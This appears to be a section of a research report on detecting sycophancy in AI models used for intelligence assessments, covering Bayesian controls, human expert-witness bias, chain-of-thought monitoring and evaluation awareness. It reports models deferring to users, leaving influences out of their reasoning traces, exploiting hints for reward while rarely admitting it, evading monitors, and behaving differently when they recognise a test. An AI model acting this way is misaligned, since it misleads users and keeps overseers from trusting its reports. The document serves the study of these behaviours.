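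Results from different test formats aren't interchangeable. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reuses the SYCON debates but requires a true-or-false answer at every turn, and warns that its figures can't be compared with the original SYCON results. It also measures whether the model keeps to its own first answer, rather than to a side it was assigned, which is closer to what an agency wants to know.

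### The same experiment on people

Expert witnesses also have a customer, either the prosecution or the defence, and in actual cases their opinions tend to favour the side that hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that data from these cases can't explain why, because the experts weren't randomly assigned to sides. Lawyers may hire experts who already agree with them.

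In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ruled out that explanation with an experiment. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived some into believing they worked for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to Big Think, the four files all came from real past cases. The experts scored each offender on two standard risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they worked for the defence.

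The largest effect was d = 0.85, where d is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a defence expert would about 73 percent of the time, instead of 50. The bias was clearer on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which left more to the expert's judgment, than on the more standardized instrument. The researchers later sent the experts their scores for comparison, but Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts still didn't see the bias in themselves.

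In a more recent experiment, reported in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case. Participants were told that they had been hired by the defence, the accessory prosecution (in Germany, a victim who joins the state's case) or the court, which served as a roughly neutral baseline. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how credible they rated the allegation, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined it than those working for the accessory prosecution did. Half the participants used the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method designed for intelligence analysts that compares each piece of evidence with several explanations, but it made no significant difference.

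An examiner who looked only at the ratings would have found nothing. An examiner who looks only at probabilities could likewise miss a difference if a model gives both users 0.50 but puts the desertions first for one and the successful checkpoint first for the other. She can check for this by recording which reports each answer cites and in what order.

Intelligence services can rarely run such an experiment on a live assessment. They would need about 64 analysts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and an agency may have only a handful who know the partner army well. Otzipka and Volbert planned to recruit 206 participants but lowered their target after many volunteers turned out to lack the necessary knowledge.

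The analysts on a live question also know who the customer is and often what he wants, so a manager could hardly persuade half of them that the customer hopes for the opposite. They sit near each other and share drafts, so they would soon discover the deception. The customer also needs one assessment by a deadline, and a version written for an imaginary customer could do harm if it reached him. Murrie and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using old cases. An agency could do the same in a training course, changing the names so that nobody recognizes the case and remembers how it turned out.

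## Separating deference from reasonable updating

A user-view test can show that a model's answer moved toward the user's view, but some of that movement may be justified if the user has first-hand knowledge, like the adviser who spent a year with the partner army. The two readings of Joe Kent's request about Tren de Aragua similarly depended on whether the customer was offering information or a preference. Before calling a shift deference, an examiner needs some idea of how reliable the customer's opinion is.

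### How far an opinion should move a judgment

Bayes' rule gives the size of the correct shift when the examiner knows how reliable the opinion is. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(she says it, if true) / P(she says it, if false)

Suppose a model reads the reports and puts the chance that the army will hold a checkpoint until June at 40 percent, which is odds of 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. The adviser then says she expects it to hold. In the past she predicted success in 70 percent of the cases where the army succeeded and in 30 percent of the cases where it failed. Her opinion therefore multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.30, or 2.33:

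0.67 × 2.33 ≈ 1.56, a probability of 1.56/2.56 ≈ 61 percent

If she had expected the checkpoint to fall, the same calculation would give 22 percent. A model that gave her opinion the right weight would therefore swing by 39 points in a user-view test, and an examiner who counted every shift as deference would wrongly fail it.

The same calculation can be run backwards to find how reliable an adviser must be to justify a given shift. If the model had jumped from 40 to 80 percent, its odds would have risen sixfold, which is justified only if the adviser is right six times out of seven, or 86 percent of the time. In the earlier example with 200 forecasts, the average rose from 50 percent to 58 for the optimist and fell to 44 for the pessimist. On a single question, those shifts would be justified if the two users were right 58 and 56 percent of the time, respectively, which is not much better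 than guessing.

How often someone is right can be misleading on its own. A commander who always predicts success will be right 70 percent of the time if the army succeeds that often, but he would have said the same before every failure, so his opinion should not change the estimate. If he instead predicts success in 90 percent of the cases where the army succeeds and 80 percent of those where it fails, a prediction of success from him should raise a 40 percent estimate of success only to 43 percent. A prediction of failure, which he rarely makes, should lower it to 25 percent.

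A model should also update on an opinion only to the extent that the opinion adds new information. If the adviser based hers on the same reports the model used, moving 21 points toward her would mostly count those reports twice.

### The same claim from different sources

A model may shift its judgment too far because the customer wants a particular answer, or because it gives too much weight to any claim it reads. Shapira and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in four recent models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra). They took multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, always the one another model had found most plausible. In one version, the user said he believed that answer. In others, the endorsement came from a friend with no stated expertise, a professor,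 a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

Models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from the user than when it came from the friend. Neither offered any support for it, so this difference is the clearest sign that the models gave the user's word extra weight. But a credible outside source swayed the models far more often than the user did. When the user reported what a tool had returned, most of the models followed his report nearly as often as they followed the tool itself, so a customer who cites a source may sway a model much more than one who only gives an opinion.

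The researchers then told models that an unnamed source was right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time, and the models followed it more often as the figure rose. In another test, the user backed one wrong answer and the outside source backed a different one. The researchers swapped the two answers between the speakers so that neither side would benefit from having the more plausible one. When models changed their answers, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin.

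A model can sensibly follow better sources more often and still shift its confidence by the wrong amount. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured these shifts in Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. They asked it which of two latitudes belonged to a city and recorded its confidence. They then showed it an answer from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy, which let them calculate the correct shift using Bayes' rule. Opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far.

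On a question with two options, advice that is right half the time carries no information. Yet Gemma changed its first answer about half the time after such advice, even when it had been 77 percent confident. It would have changed some of those answers anyway, because its replies vary from run to run. But the adviser was an imaginary program with no stake in the answer, so the overreaction is hard to explain as an attempt to please a customer. A model like this will look sycophantic in any test where only the user disagrees with it.

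In these runs, Gemma could not see its first answer, and it changed that answer after opposing advice 85 percent of the time. When the first answer was visible, the rate was 39 percent. An examiner who shows a model its earlier judgment in some runs but not others could mistake this difference for an effect of the customer.

### Who will see the answer

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models defer less to a user who won't see the answer. They told models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both versions, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's wrong claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both.

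Models that ignored the instruction would have produced the same result. To check for this, the researchers asked the models who would receive the answer, and added a side task in which the best choice depended on whether the user would receive it. They concluded that the models could identify the audience and act on that information.

This is fairly good evidence that the models weren't hiding a different answer from the user only because he would read the reply. It is weaker evidence about how the tendency arose. If training had rewarded agreement, a model might have learned to agree with any opinion a user states, no matter who reads the reply, just as an analyst who has learned to avoid gloomy words may avoid them even in her private notes.

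### Stubbornness that looks like independence

A model that never changes its answer will pass every test that measures only deference. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had first answered incorrectly, with the user or a credible source suggesting the correct answer. With these added, half of all the suggestions were helpful.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
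|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 accepted users' suggestions much less often than Sonnet 5 did, but it was only slightly more likely to accept a suggestion from a textbook or an expert than one from a user. Half the suggestions were correct, so its overall rate of 27 percent for credible sources means that it accepted at most 54 percent of their correct suggestions. Sonnet 5 accepted 78 percent of the suggestions that users made without any support, including at least 56 percent of the wrong ones.

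Sonnet 5 also accepted nearly every wrong answer from a credible source, which is easier to defend. Shapira and colleagues hold that an update should be judged by the support available at the time, and a reader who trusts a good textbook isn't unreasonable just because the book turns out to be wrong.

These figures also make one of Huang and Zhang's results less reassuring. Opposing opinions did not shift Opus 5's moral verdicts in their test, but that may be because the model rarely revises its answers, whoever disagrees.

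Attempts to reduce deference can also reduce reasonable updating. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models to resist the user's suggestions, the models also followed credible sources less, although the instructions mentioned only the user. The researchers then zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers in each of two small open models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the influence of a user's wrong claim, measured in log-odds, fell by 35 percent, while the influence of a reliable source's correct claim fell by 53 percent. In Qwen2.5 7B, the user's influence fell by 42 percent and the source's by 25 percent.

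Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the trade-off after retraining by recording how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user pushed a wrong one, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading a reference note. Training Llama 3.1 8B to hold its ground on a set of fact-checking questions cut unjustified changes by 32.9 points, but it also cut justified corrections by about 50 points. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because the same kind of training on questions about obscure people and things cut unjustified changes by 41.9 points and raised justified corrections by about 10.

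Ma and colleagues also presented the reference note as something the user thought. All four of their models then made fewer corrections on average. Qwen3 8B's correction rate fell from 53.7 to 40.0 percent. A model can therefore give in to a user's bare insistence and still undervalue real evidence from the same user. This is a serious fault for an intelligence agency, because a commander may have reports that nobody else has.

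All these rates may depend on how much the model can write before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the balance between abandoning correct answers and correcting wrong ones changes with how long the reply is allowed to be. Shapira and colleagues required single-letter answers, so their percentages may not hold for a model that drafts a full assessment.

### Controls that need no answer key

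Shapira and colleagues used known answers to choose the wrong options and to sort helpful suggestions from harmful ones. They also compared replies with each other across sources, levels of reliability and audiences, which doesn't require a known answer. An examiner can make all three comparisons when asking whether the partner army will hold the checkpoint, using one set of prompts that includes a prediction that it will and another that includes a prediction that it won't.

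| Control | What the examiner changes | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The user's own opinion becomes the opinion of another adviser with the same experience | The model moves further for the user |
| Stated reliability | The user has been right on 50, 70 or 90 percent of similar forecasts | The shift is larger than Bayes' rule allows |
| Audience | The user will read the answer, or only an outside reviewer will | The model moves further when the user will read it |
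| New evidence | A new field report clearly points one way, and the user gives no opinion | The model hardly moves, which suggests stubbornness |

The speakers in the source comparison need equal expertise, because comparing a user with a professor changes both who wants the answer and how much the speaker knows. Even when expertise is matched, a user who passes on another adviser's opinion may seem to share it, so the model may defer to him in both versions. On the other hand, a first-hand opinion can deserve a little more trust than a second-hand one.

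The 50 percent version is especially useful for yes-or-no forecasts. If the examiner specifies that the user is right half the time whichever outcome he predicts, his opinion should not affect the forecast. The examiner can then score any shift as an error without knowing what will happen.

Reasonable updating is harder to test without an answer key, but people can often agree on which direction new evidence should move an answer. Even if nobody knows whether an army is improving, a report that a unit sold its ammunition should make the model's assessment less optimistic. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) has a suitable design, with four versions of each question: neutral, with unsupported pressure from the user, with new information, and with both. In the version with both, the model's original answer, the user's answer and the answer that the new information supports are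 all different, so the model's choice shows whether it kept its original answer, deferred to the user or updated on the information.

That paper keeps only questions that the model first answers correctly. For a forecast, the examiner can drop this requirement and compare the sizes of the model's updates instead. If the ammunition report lowers the estimate by 15 points when the user is silent but by only 3 when he is hopeful, his optimism has weakened the model's response to the evidence.

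### Scoring shifts against Bayes' rule

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) developed two measures that need no correct answers. They tested six models on how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country.

One of their measures is a source swap. The prompt says that either a named stranger or the user believes an outcome will occur, and the researchers subtract the log-odds of the model's estimate in the stranger's version from those in the user's version. The extra shift for the user was 1.163 in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, and 0.069 in Claude Haiku 4.5. If the logarithms are natural, these shifts would raise a 50 percent estimate by about 26 and 2 percentage points.

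Compared with the version with no opinion, GPT-4o mini's estimates moved by 0.398 when the opinion was the user's and by 0.323 when it was a stranger's. Only the difference, 0.075, depended on the opinion being the user's, so a test without the stranger version would have overstated the user's effect about fivefold.

The other measure scores the model against its own stated probabilities. The researchers ask for the chance of an outcome X before any evidence, and then for the chance of seeing the evidence E if X is true and if it is false. From these they calculate where the model should end up:

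P*(X given E) = P(E if X) × P(X) / [P(E if X) × P(X) + P(E if not X) × (1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model puts the probability of X at 40 percent before seeing the evidence, and the probability of seeing that evidence at 60 percent if X is true and 30 percent if X is false. By Bayes' rule, its probability for X after seeing the evidence should be about 57 percent. If the model answers 50 percent when the user expresses no preference, it is 7 points too low. If it answers 60 percent when the user hopes X is true, it is only 3 points too high, so its error is smaller even though it deferred to the user.

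In the experiment, the user's opinion raised GPT-4o mini's error by about 10 points when the model had already moved too far on the evidence, and lowered it by about the same amount when the model had not moved far enough. Across all the questions, the change in error was close to zero. The overall figure alone would have hidden both effects, so the change in error works best as a measure alongside the size of the shift.

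The method assumes that the model's stated probabilities are a fair standard, but even a perfectly consistent model can be badly wrong. The method also depends on the quality of the evidence, most of which another AI model wrote. Outside reviewers rated 77 percent of the sampled evidence as high-quality for the conversation task and 92 percent for the moral task.

The most important assumption is that the user's opinion carries no weight as evidence. Atwell and colleagues write that a rational agent should treat that opinion as evidence, but their formula includes only the separate evidence E. Leaving the opinion out is reasonable when the user is a stranger guessing how a conversation will end, but it would wrongly penalize a model for giving weight to the view of the adviser who spent a year with the partner army.

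To separate deference from reasonable updating, *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) uses claims on which an ordinary user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, such as the effect of social media on teenagers' anxiety. It also excludes prompts that contain fresh evidence. AI judges then estimate how strongly the user and the model each appear to believe a claim. The score is the slope of the model's log-odds on the user's, multiplied by 100, so a score of 20 means the model's log-odds shift about a fifth as much as the user's.

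Among the leading models of August 2026, scores in conversation ran from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, every model scored higher, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19. A staff officer who asks for "a paragraph on the army's progress" similarly takes it for granted that the army is making progress. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that an unreasonably rigid model could also score well, so the test needs a separate check on useful updating.

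The view of a customer with private knowledge must get some weight, but the correct weight is often unknown. Few commanders have a scored record of forecasts, and a commander's record on troop movements may be a poor guide to how well he judges morale. The examiner could ask the model how likely the customer would be to hold his view if it were false, but a deferential model may flatter the customer in that answer too. Shapira and colleagues argue that the weight should depend on the system's role and what is at stake, and they don't propose a general rule.

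An examiner can still report how reliable the customer would have to be to justify the shift. The model's jump from 40 to 80 percent, for example, is reasonable only if the customer is right at least 86 percent of the time on such questions. People who know the customer can then debate whether he or she is that reliable.

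## Reading a model's reasoning for signs of deference

Comparing a model's answers shows how far a user's view moved them, but not how it did so. An examiner can look for an explanation in the reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought, or CoT), which is the text a model writes while working toward an answer. Suppose a model raises its estimate for the partner army after the adviser says she expects it to succeed. If the trace includes "she has put a year into this, so I should be encouraging", a likely explanation is that the model was trying to encourage her.

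### One author and no second office

The nearest equivalent to a reasoning trace in an intelligence agency is the coordination record. Both are produced while the judgment is being formed, and either can contain a reason missing from the final text, as Joe Kent's emails did. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available models had followed a misleading hint, and searched the trace and the answer separately for words connected with the hint. Such words appeared only in the trace in 55.4 percent of cases, only in the answer in 0.5 percent, in both in 32.4 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. The method favours the trace, because a text of several thousand words is more likely than a short answer to contain any given word. Still, a reader who saw only the answers would have found no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases.

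The two kinds of record also differ in ways that affect how an examiner can use them.

| | Coordination record | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Several people in different offices | One model |
| Objections | Another office can object and file its reasons | The same model writes both sides |
| Pressure on the form | Office habits and the fear of a leak | Training, which may favour some kinds of text |
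| Repetition | The exchange happened once | The model writes a new trace at every run |
| What is missing | Conversations and deleted files | Any influence that never appeared in the text |
| Access | Depends on archives and clearances | Depends on the developer |

The most serious difference is that a model's reasoning has no second author. Historians know about the military's ceiling on enemy numbers in Vietnam partly because CIA officers complained about it in cables. A model may write "on the other hand, ammunition is still going missing", but if the user's optimism has affected the model, it may have affected that sentence too.

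An examiner can run the same prompt a hundred times and count how often the model's reasoning mentions the user. Reruns are evidence of the model's habits, but they don't show what it wrote when it produced a disputed assessment. The examiner needs the original reasoning trace for that, so an agency should save traces along with the answers.

An examiner may not be able to read a model's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic offers a setting that returns the raw trace, while OpenAI gives outside users only summaries of its models' reasoning. Google shows the full text in one of its consoles but not to programs that call the model. A summary could easily omit the one sentence about the user's hopes that the examiner needs to see.

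### Pairing the traces

The examiner starts by running a user-view test and saving every trace. She then checks whether the traces of answers that moved toward the user's view mention that view. She should also read the traces of answers that didn't move, to learn how often the model mentions the user's view without changing its answer.

It is easiest to tell which answers the user's view changed when the model nearly always gives the same answer without it. If the model instead says "yes" in 50 of 100 neutral runs and in 70 of 100 runs for an optimist, the optimist's view accounts for about 20 of those 70 answers, but nobody can tell which 20. It therefore means very little if any one trace doesn't mention the view. For such questions, the examiner can report only how often the model mentions the view in each group of runs.

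In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues gave seven models job, loan and university applications that had no answer key, in pairs that differed in one attribute. They looked for attributes that shifted decisions in a consistent direction, then checked the models' reasoning in the pairs where the decision flipped. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application included a sentence saying the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, the model called the applicant's debts too heavy in one version but decided in the other that good credit outweighed the same debts.

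Each of those traces looks like an ordinary argument about debt when read alone, so an examiner should compare them to see whether the model interprets the same report differently. For an optimistic user, it might treat the fall in desertions as a sign of better morale, and for a pessimistic user, as a sign that everyone who wanted to leave has already left. If such a difference recurs over many runs, it shows how the judgment bent, even if neither trace mentions the user.

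### Moved or not, mentioned or not

Each answer falls into one of four cells.

| | Trace mentions the user's view | Trace doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer moved** | The view had an effect, and the trace suggests a route | The view had an effect, but the trace doesn't help to explain it |
| **Answer didn't move** | The model took note of the view and gave the same answer | Neither check found anything |

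When an answer has changed and the reasoning trace mentions the adviser's view, the examiner still has to read what the model wrote about that view. "She has watched these troops for a year" treats her opinion as evidence, so some change may be reasonable. If the model wrote "She will be disappointed", it was considering what she wants to hear, which suggests deference.

Suppose 100 answers moved toward the user and 30 of their traces mention the user's view. Someone relying on traces alone would miss the other 70 and couldn't tell how many they had missed, because only the paired prompts reveal them. Those 70 traces don't show that the model concealed anything, since the view may have changed the answer without appearing in the text.

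A model can mention the user's view without having changed its answer to match. It may write "I agree with the user's assessment" when it gives the same answer to a neutral prompt, and a reader who hasn't seen that neutral answer would wrongly suspect deference.

If the answer didn't change and the reasoning trace doesn't mention the user's view, the finding is only as reliable as the user-view test. A test with yes-or-no answers, for example, would record some smaller shifts as no change.

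### How often models mention what moved them

A model's explanation can leave out an influence on its answer. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that in 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention the features.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested newer models trained to reason at length. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model that used a hint acknowledged it in its reasoning. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young's papers differ on whether the 39 percent covers every kind of hint or only the sycophantic ones.

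Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong option that the hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often.

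Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. He suggests the rates differ because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and his judge accepted more as acknowledgement. Each model ran only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, and those traces would have had no influence to acknowledge. An agency can't treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

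The kind of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4 percent of the time, but a Stanford professor's opinion only 53.9 percent. Young labels the professor's opinion a "sycophancy" hint, although the professor is a third party and the user states no view.

The 53.9 percent, which came from Claude Sonnet 4's coding, also depends heavily on the judge. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared several ways of coding the same changed answers. Among the 2,034 answers that followed the professor, a keyword search backed by a panel of AI judges found an acknowledgement in 97.3 percent. This method and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed barely more often than chance. They disagreed on traces in which the model mentions the professor's answer, writes that it has analysed the problem, and then reports reaching the same answer. The keyword search counts this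 as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether the hint served as a reason, and it tended to accept the model's claim to have worked out the answer independently.

Young considers both readings defensible, and they are if the trace is the only evidence. The paired run makes the claim of independent analysis harder to believe, because the model chose a different answer when the professor's view was absent. An examiner can avoid some of the confusion by sorting traces into those that don't mention the view, those that only mention it, and those that give it as a reason.

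### When the opinion is the user's

There is less evidence about users' own opinions. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested a hint closer to this case, telling models that "a user who is usually correct" believed in a wrong answer. Models chose that answer in 45.5 percent of trials and acknowledged the hint in 43.6 percent. Mehta concludes that such influence is systematically hidden, but the 43.6 percent covers all trials, including those where the model ignored the hint. With about 110 trials, that is 50 answers that followed the user and 48 acknowledgements. Anywhere from none to nearly all of the 48 could have come from trials where the model followed the user, so the figures don't show how often the influence was hidden.

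Mehta's results are more useful as a warning against asking models to report what influenced them. Models told to look for hints acknowledged them much more often, but they also reported a hint in 68.2 percent of trials that had none. In another experiment, the instruction raised the share of answers that followed a misleading hint from 29.5 to 53.2 percent. An examiner who wants to treat the mention of a hint as evidence should leave such instructions out. Simply telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

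*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a test, FACE-Eval, that is closer to what an intelligence agency would need. The model receives information about a user's leanings, then helps the user with a decision, such as whether tax credits for clean energy are sound policy. Sometimes a summary states the user's preference, and sometimes the model has to infer it from emails, chat messages or browsing history. The examiners check whether the model's decision shifts toward the preference and whether a second model can detect the shift by reading only the reasoning trace. Agency staff often give a model a folder of correspondence along with a question, so the version with emails would be a good one to copy.

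### When a task needs long reasoning

Defenders of reading traces object that these hints make monitoring unusually hard, because a model can adopt a suggested answer without working anything out and so may have nothing to write down. They argue that on a difficult enough task, the model has to reason in the text, and the trace becomes part of how it decides. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute this argument to Emmons and colleagues (2025). *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) likewise states that successful monitoring depends on complex reasoning requiring a written trace.

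*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for checking a model's reasoning for deference. The researchers showed five models images with questions that had known answers, and had a user assert a wrong answer. AI judges compared each response with the one the model had given without pressure. The reasoning trace and the answer nearly always bent toward the user's claim together. In single exchanges, the share of traces that bent differed from the share of answers that bent by only 1.39 percentage points on average. The judges saw the answer while rating the reasoning, which may have made the match look closer than it was. They could also compare the trace with the model's reasoning without pressure, which an ordinary reader would not have.

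The researchers then took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure tested. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before being pressured, left the user's wrong claim in the prompt, and let the model write only the answer. This restored the correct answer in 79.2 percent of the answers on mathematics problems, but only 31.4 percent of those on pathology images.

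The mathematics result fits the defenders' argument, since the answer mostly followed the reasoning. If the restored text already stated its conclusion, though, the model may have just copied it. The pathology result is probably a better guide to the partner army, because deciding whether mixed reports add up to improvement seems more like reading an image than solving an equation. A model may write pages about desertions and checkpoints and then choose 65 percent instead of 55 in a single line, and the user's hopes could affect only that line.

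*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports similar evidence from MonitorBench, a 2026 test by Wang and colleagues. Traces were harder to monitor when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition changed the steps leading to it. A field report gives a model something to reason about, while a commander's opinion without evidence works more like a suggested answer. Traces may therefore reveal the influence of the commander's evidence more reliably than the influence of his wishes.

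Reading a trace for deference doesn't require it to be an accurate account of the model's internal computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls that property faithfulness and distinguishes it from monitorability, which is whether a reader can detect a particular behaviour from the trace. In one experiment, a monitor correctly separated answers that an authority's hint had changed from answers it hadn't, although seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. In another, on security flaws, the researchers found evidence of the relevant internal activity, but the monitor did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. A good result on one behaviour therefore doesn't show that traces will reveal deference to a user.

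### What training does to the trace

If graders read a model's reasoning traces during training and mark down sentences such as "the user is hoping for a yes", the model may learn to omit them but still give the answer the user wants. One proposed safeguard is to hide the traces from graders during training, so that models aren't rewarded for omitting such sentences.

Keeping graders away from traces removes one cause of mentions disappearing, but it doesn't train the model to include them. Young cites a warning by Korbak and colleagues (2025) that when rewards depend only on the final answer, nothing directly keeps the reasoning legible. According to Young, training that rewarded outcomes in the Anthropic study improved acknowledgement modestly before the gains levelled off, and when training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.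 The safeguard still seems worth using, but an examiner can't infer from it that a model's traces are complete.

The problem may also grow as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better able to control what it wrote in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI found this largely in tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so the result doesn't measure how often Astra mentions a user's opinion in ordinary work. The company said that preserving monitorability remained a core goal, but that developers also needed ways to audit models beyond reading the trace.

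Fortune (2026) reported a related worry about Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which a model repeats some of its internal computation before writing the next word. Several safety researchers worried less about Astra's own traces than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning no longer appeared in readable text. An examiner could then no longer check the reasoning for deference, though she could still run the paired prompts.

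### What a mention and a silence are worth

In the earlier example, 100 answers moved, 30 of them with a mention. Suppose the examiner also has 400 answers that didn't move and sorts all 500 traces into three groups. These figures are also invented.

| What the trace contains | Moved | Didn't move | Share that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the user's view as a reason | 20 | 2 | 91% |
| Mentions the view, but not as a reason | 10 | 38 | 21% |
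| Doesn't mention the view | 70 | 360 | 16% |

Of the 500 answers, 100 moved, so before reading any trace, the examiner would put the chance that a given answer moved at 20 percent. That chance rises to 91 percent if the trace gives the user's view as a reason, but falls only to 16 percent if the trace doesn't mention the user's view. A passing mention hardly changes it.

Even an explicit statement of deference doesn't prove that deference changed the answer, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. Islam and colleagues found that in 3.3 percent of single exchanges, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning bent toward the user while its answer stayed correct. But if a model writes, unprompted, that it is choosing the higher figure because the commander wants good news, the examiner can test that specific claim by removing the commander's view and running the question again.

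The examiner could learn more from silence if the model usually mentioned such influences. If the traces had mentioned the influence for 90 of the 100 moved answers, and the traces for the unmoved answers had stayed the same, a silent trace would lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 3. She can learn that rate only by running paired prompts on the model her agency uses, with opinions like those its customers hold, and she would have to measure it again after each update.

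## When the model recognises the test

Examiners use a user-view test to learn how a model treats real users, but they invent the user in the prompt. If the model recognises this and answers more independently as a result, it will pass the test and still defer to real users. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

The model can't compare the optimist's and pessimist's versions, because each runs in a new conversation. But a single prompt can still look artificial. A test prompt often has one tidy question, an unnecessary sentence of opinion, and an instruction to reply with a number or a letter, whereas a real staff officer might paste in a messy file, ask three things at once and mention a deadline.

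Recognition doesn't always distort the result. If a model becomes more cautious under test and lowers every forecast by 5 points, the change affects both versions equally and cancels when the examiner subtracts one from the other. The swing is misleading only if recognition changes how far the model moves toward the user. If q is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, then

measured swing = q × (swing when it does) + (1 − q) × (swing when it doesn't)

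Suppose a model's forecasts swing by 14 points in ordinary use but by only 2 when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test in half the runs, the examiner will measure a swing of 8 points. If it recognises the test in every run, she will measure 2 and probably pass the model.

The example assumes that a model treats a test it doesn't recognise like ordinary use, but real conversations differ from test prompts in other ways that may affect its answers. After months of messages from the same commander, a model may answer him differently than it would in a test, even if it doesn't recognise the test.

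### What a user's history adds

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a history in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, asking it whatever they normally would. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, in one continuous conversation.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no history, with a student's conversations placed before the question, and with a memory profile (a summary of the student extracted from those conversations).

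| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |

The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain more of the increase than the facts about the student do. Sycophantic answers also rose even when the researchers substituted long, unrelated conversations that contained nothing about any user, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama's results are the least reliable, because it produced nonsense after 38 percent of the students' conversations and the researchers left those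 out.

In a second experiment, the students rated how closely two models' explanations of policy matched their own politics. The history alone made no significant difference, but when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations matched those politics more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This is closer to the intelligence customer's situation, because a commander who often discusses the partner army with the same assistant may never have to state his hopes. A test that relies on a stated opinion would miss the effect of what the model has inferred.

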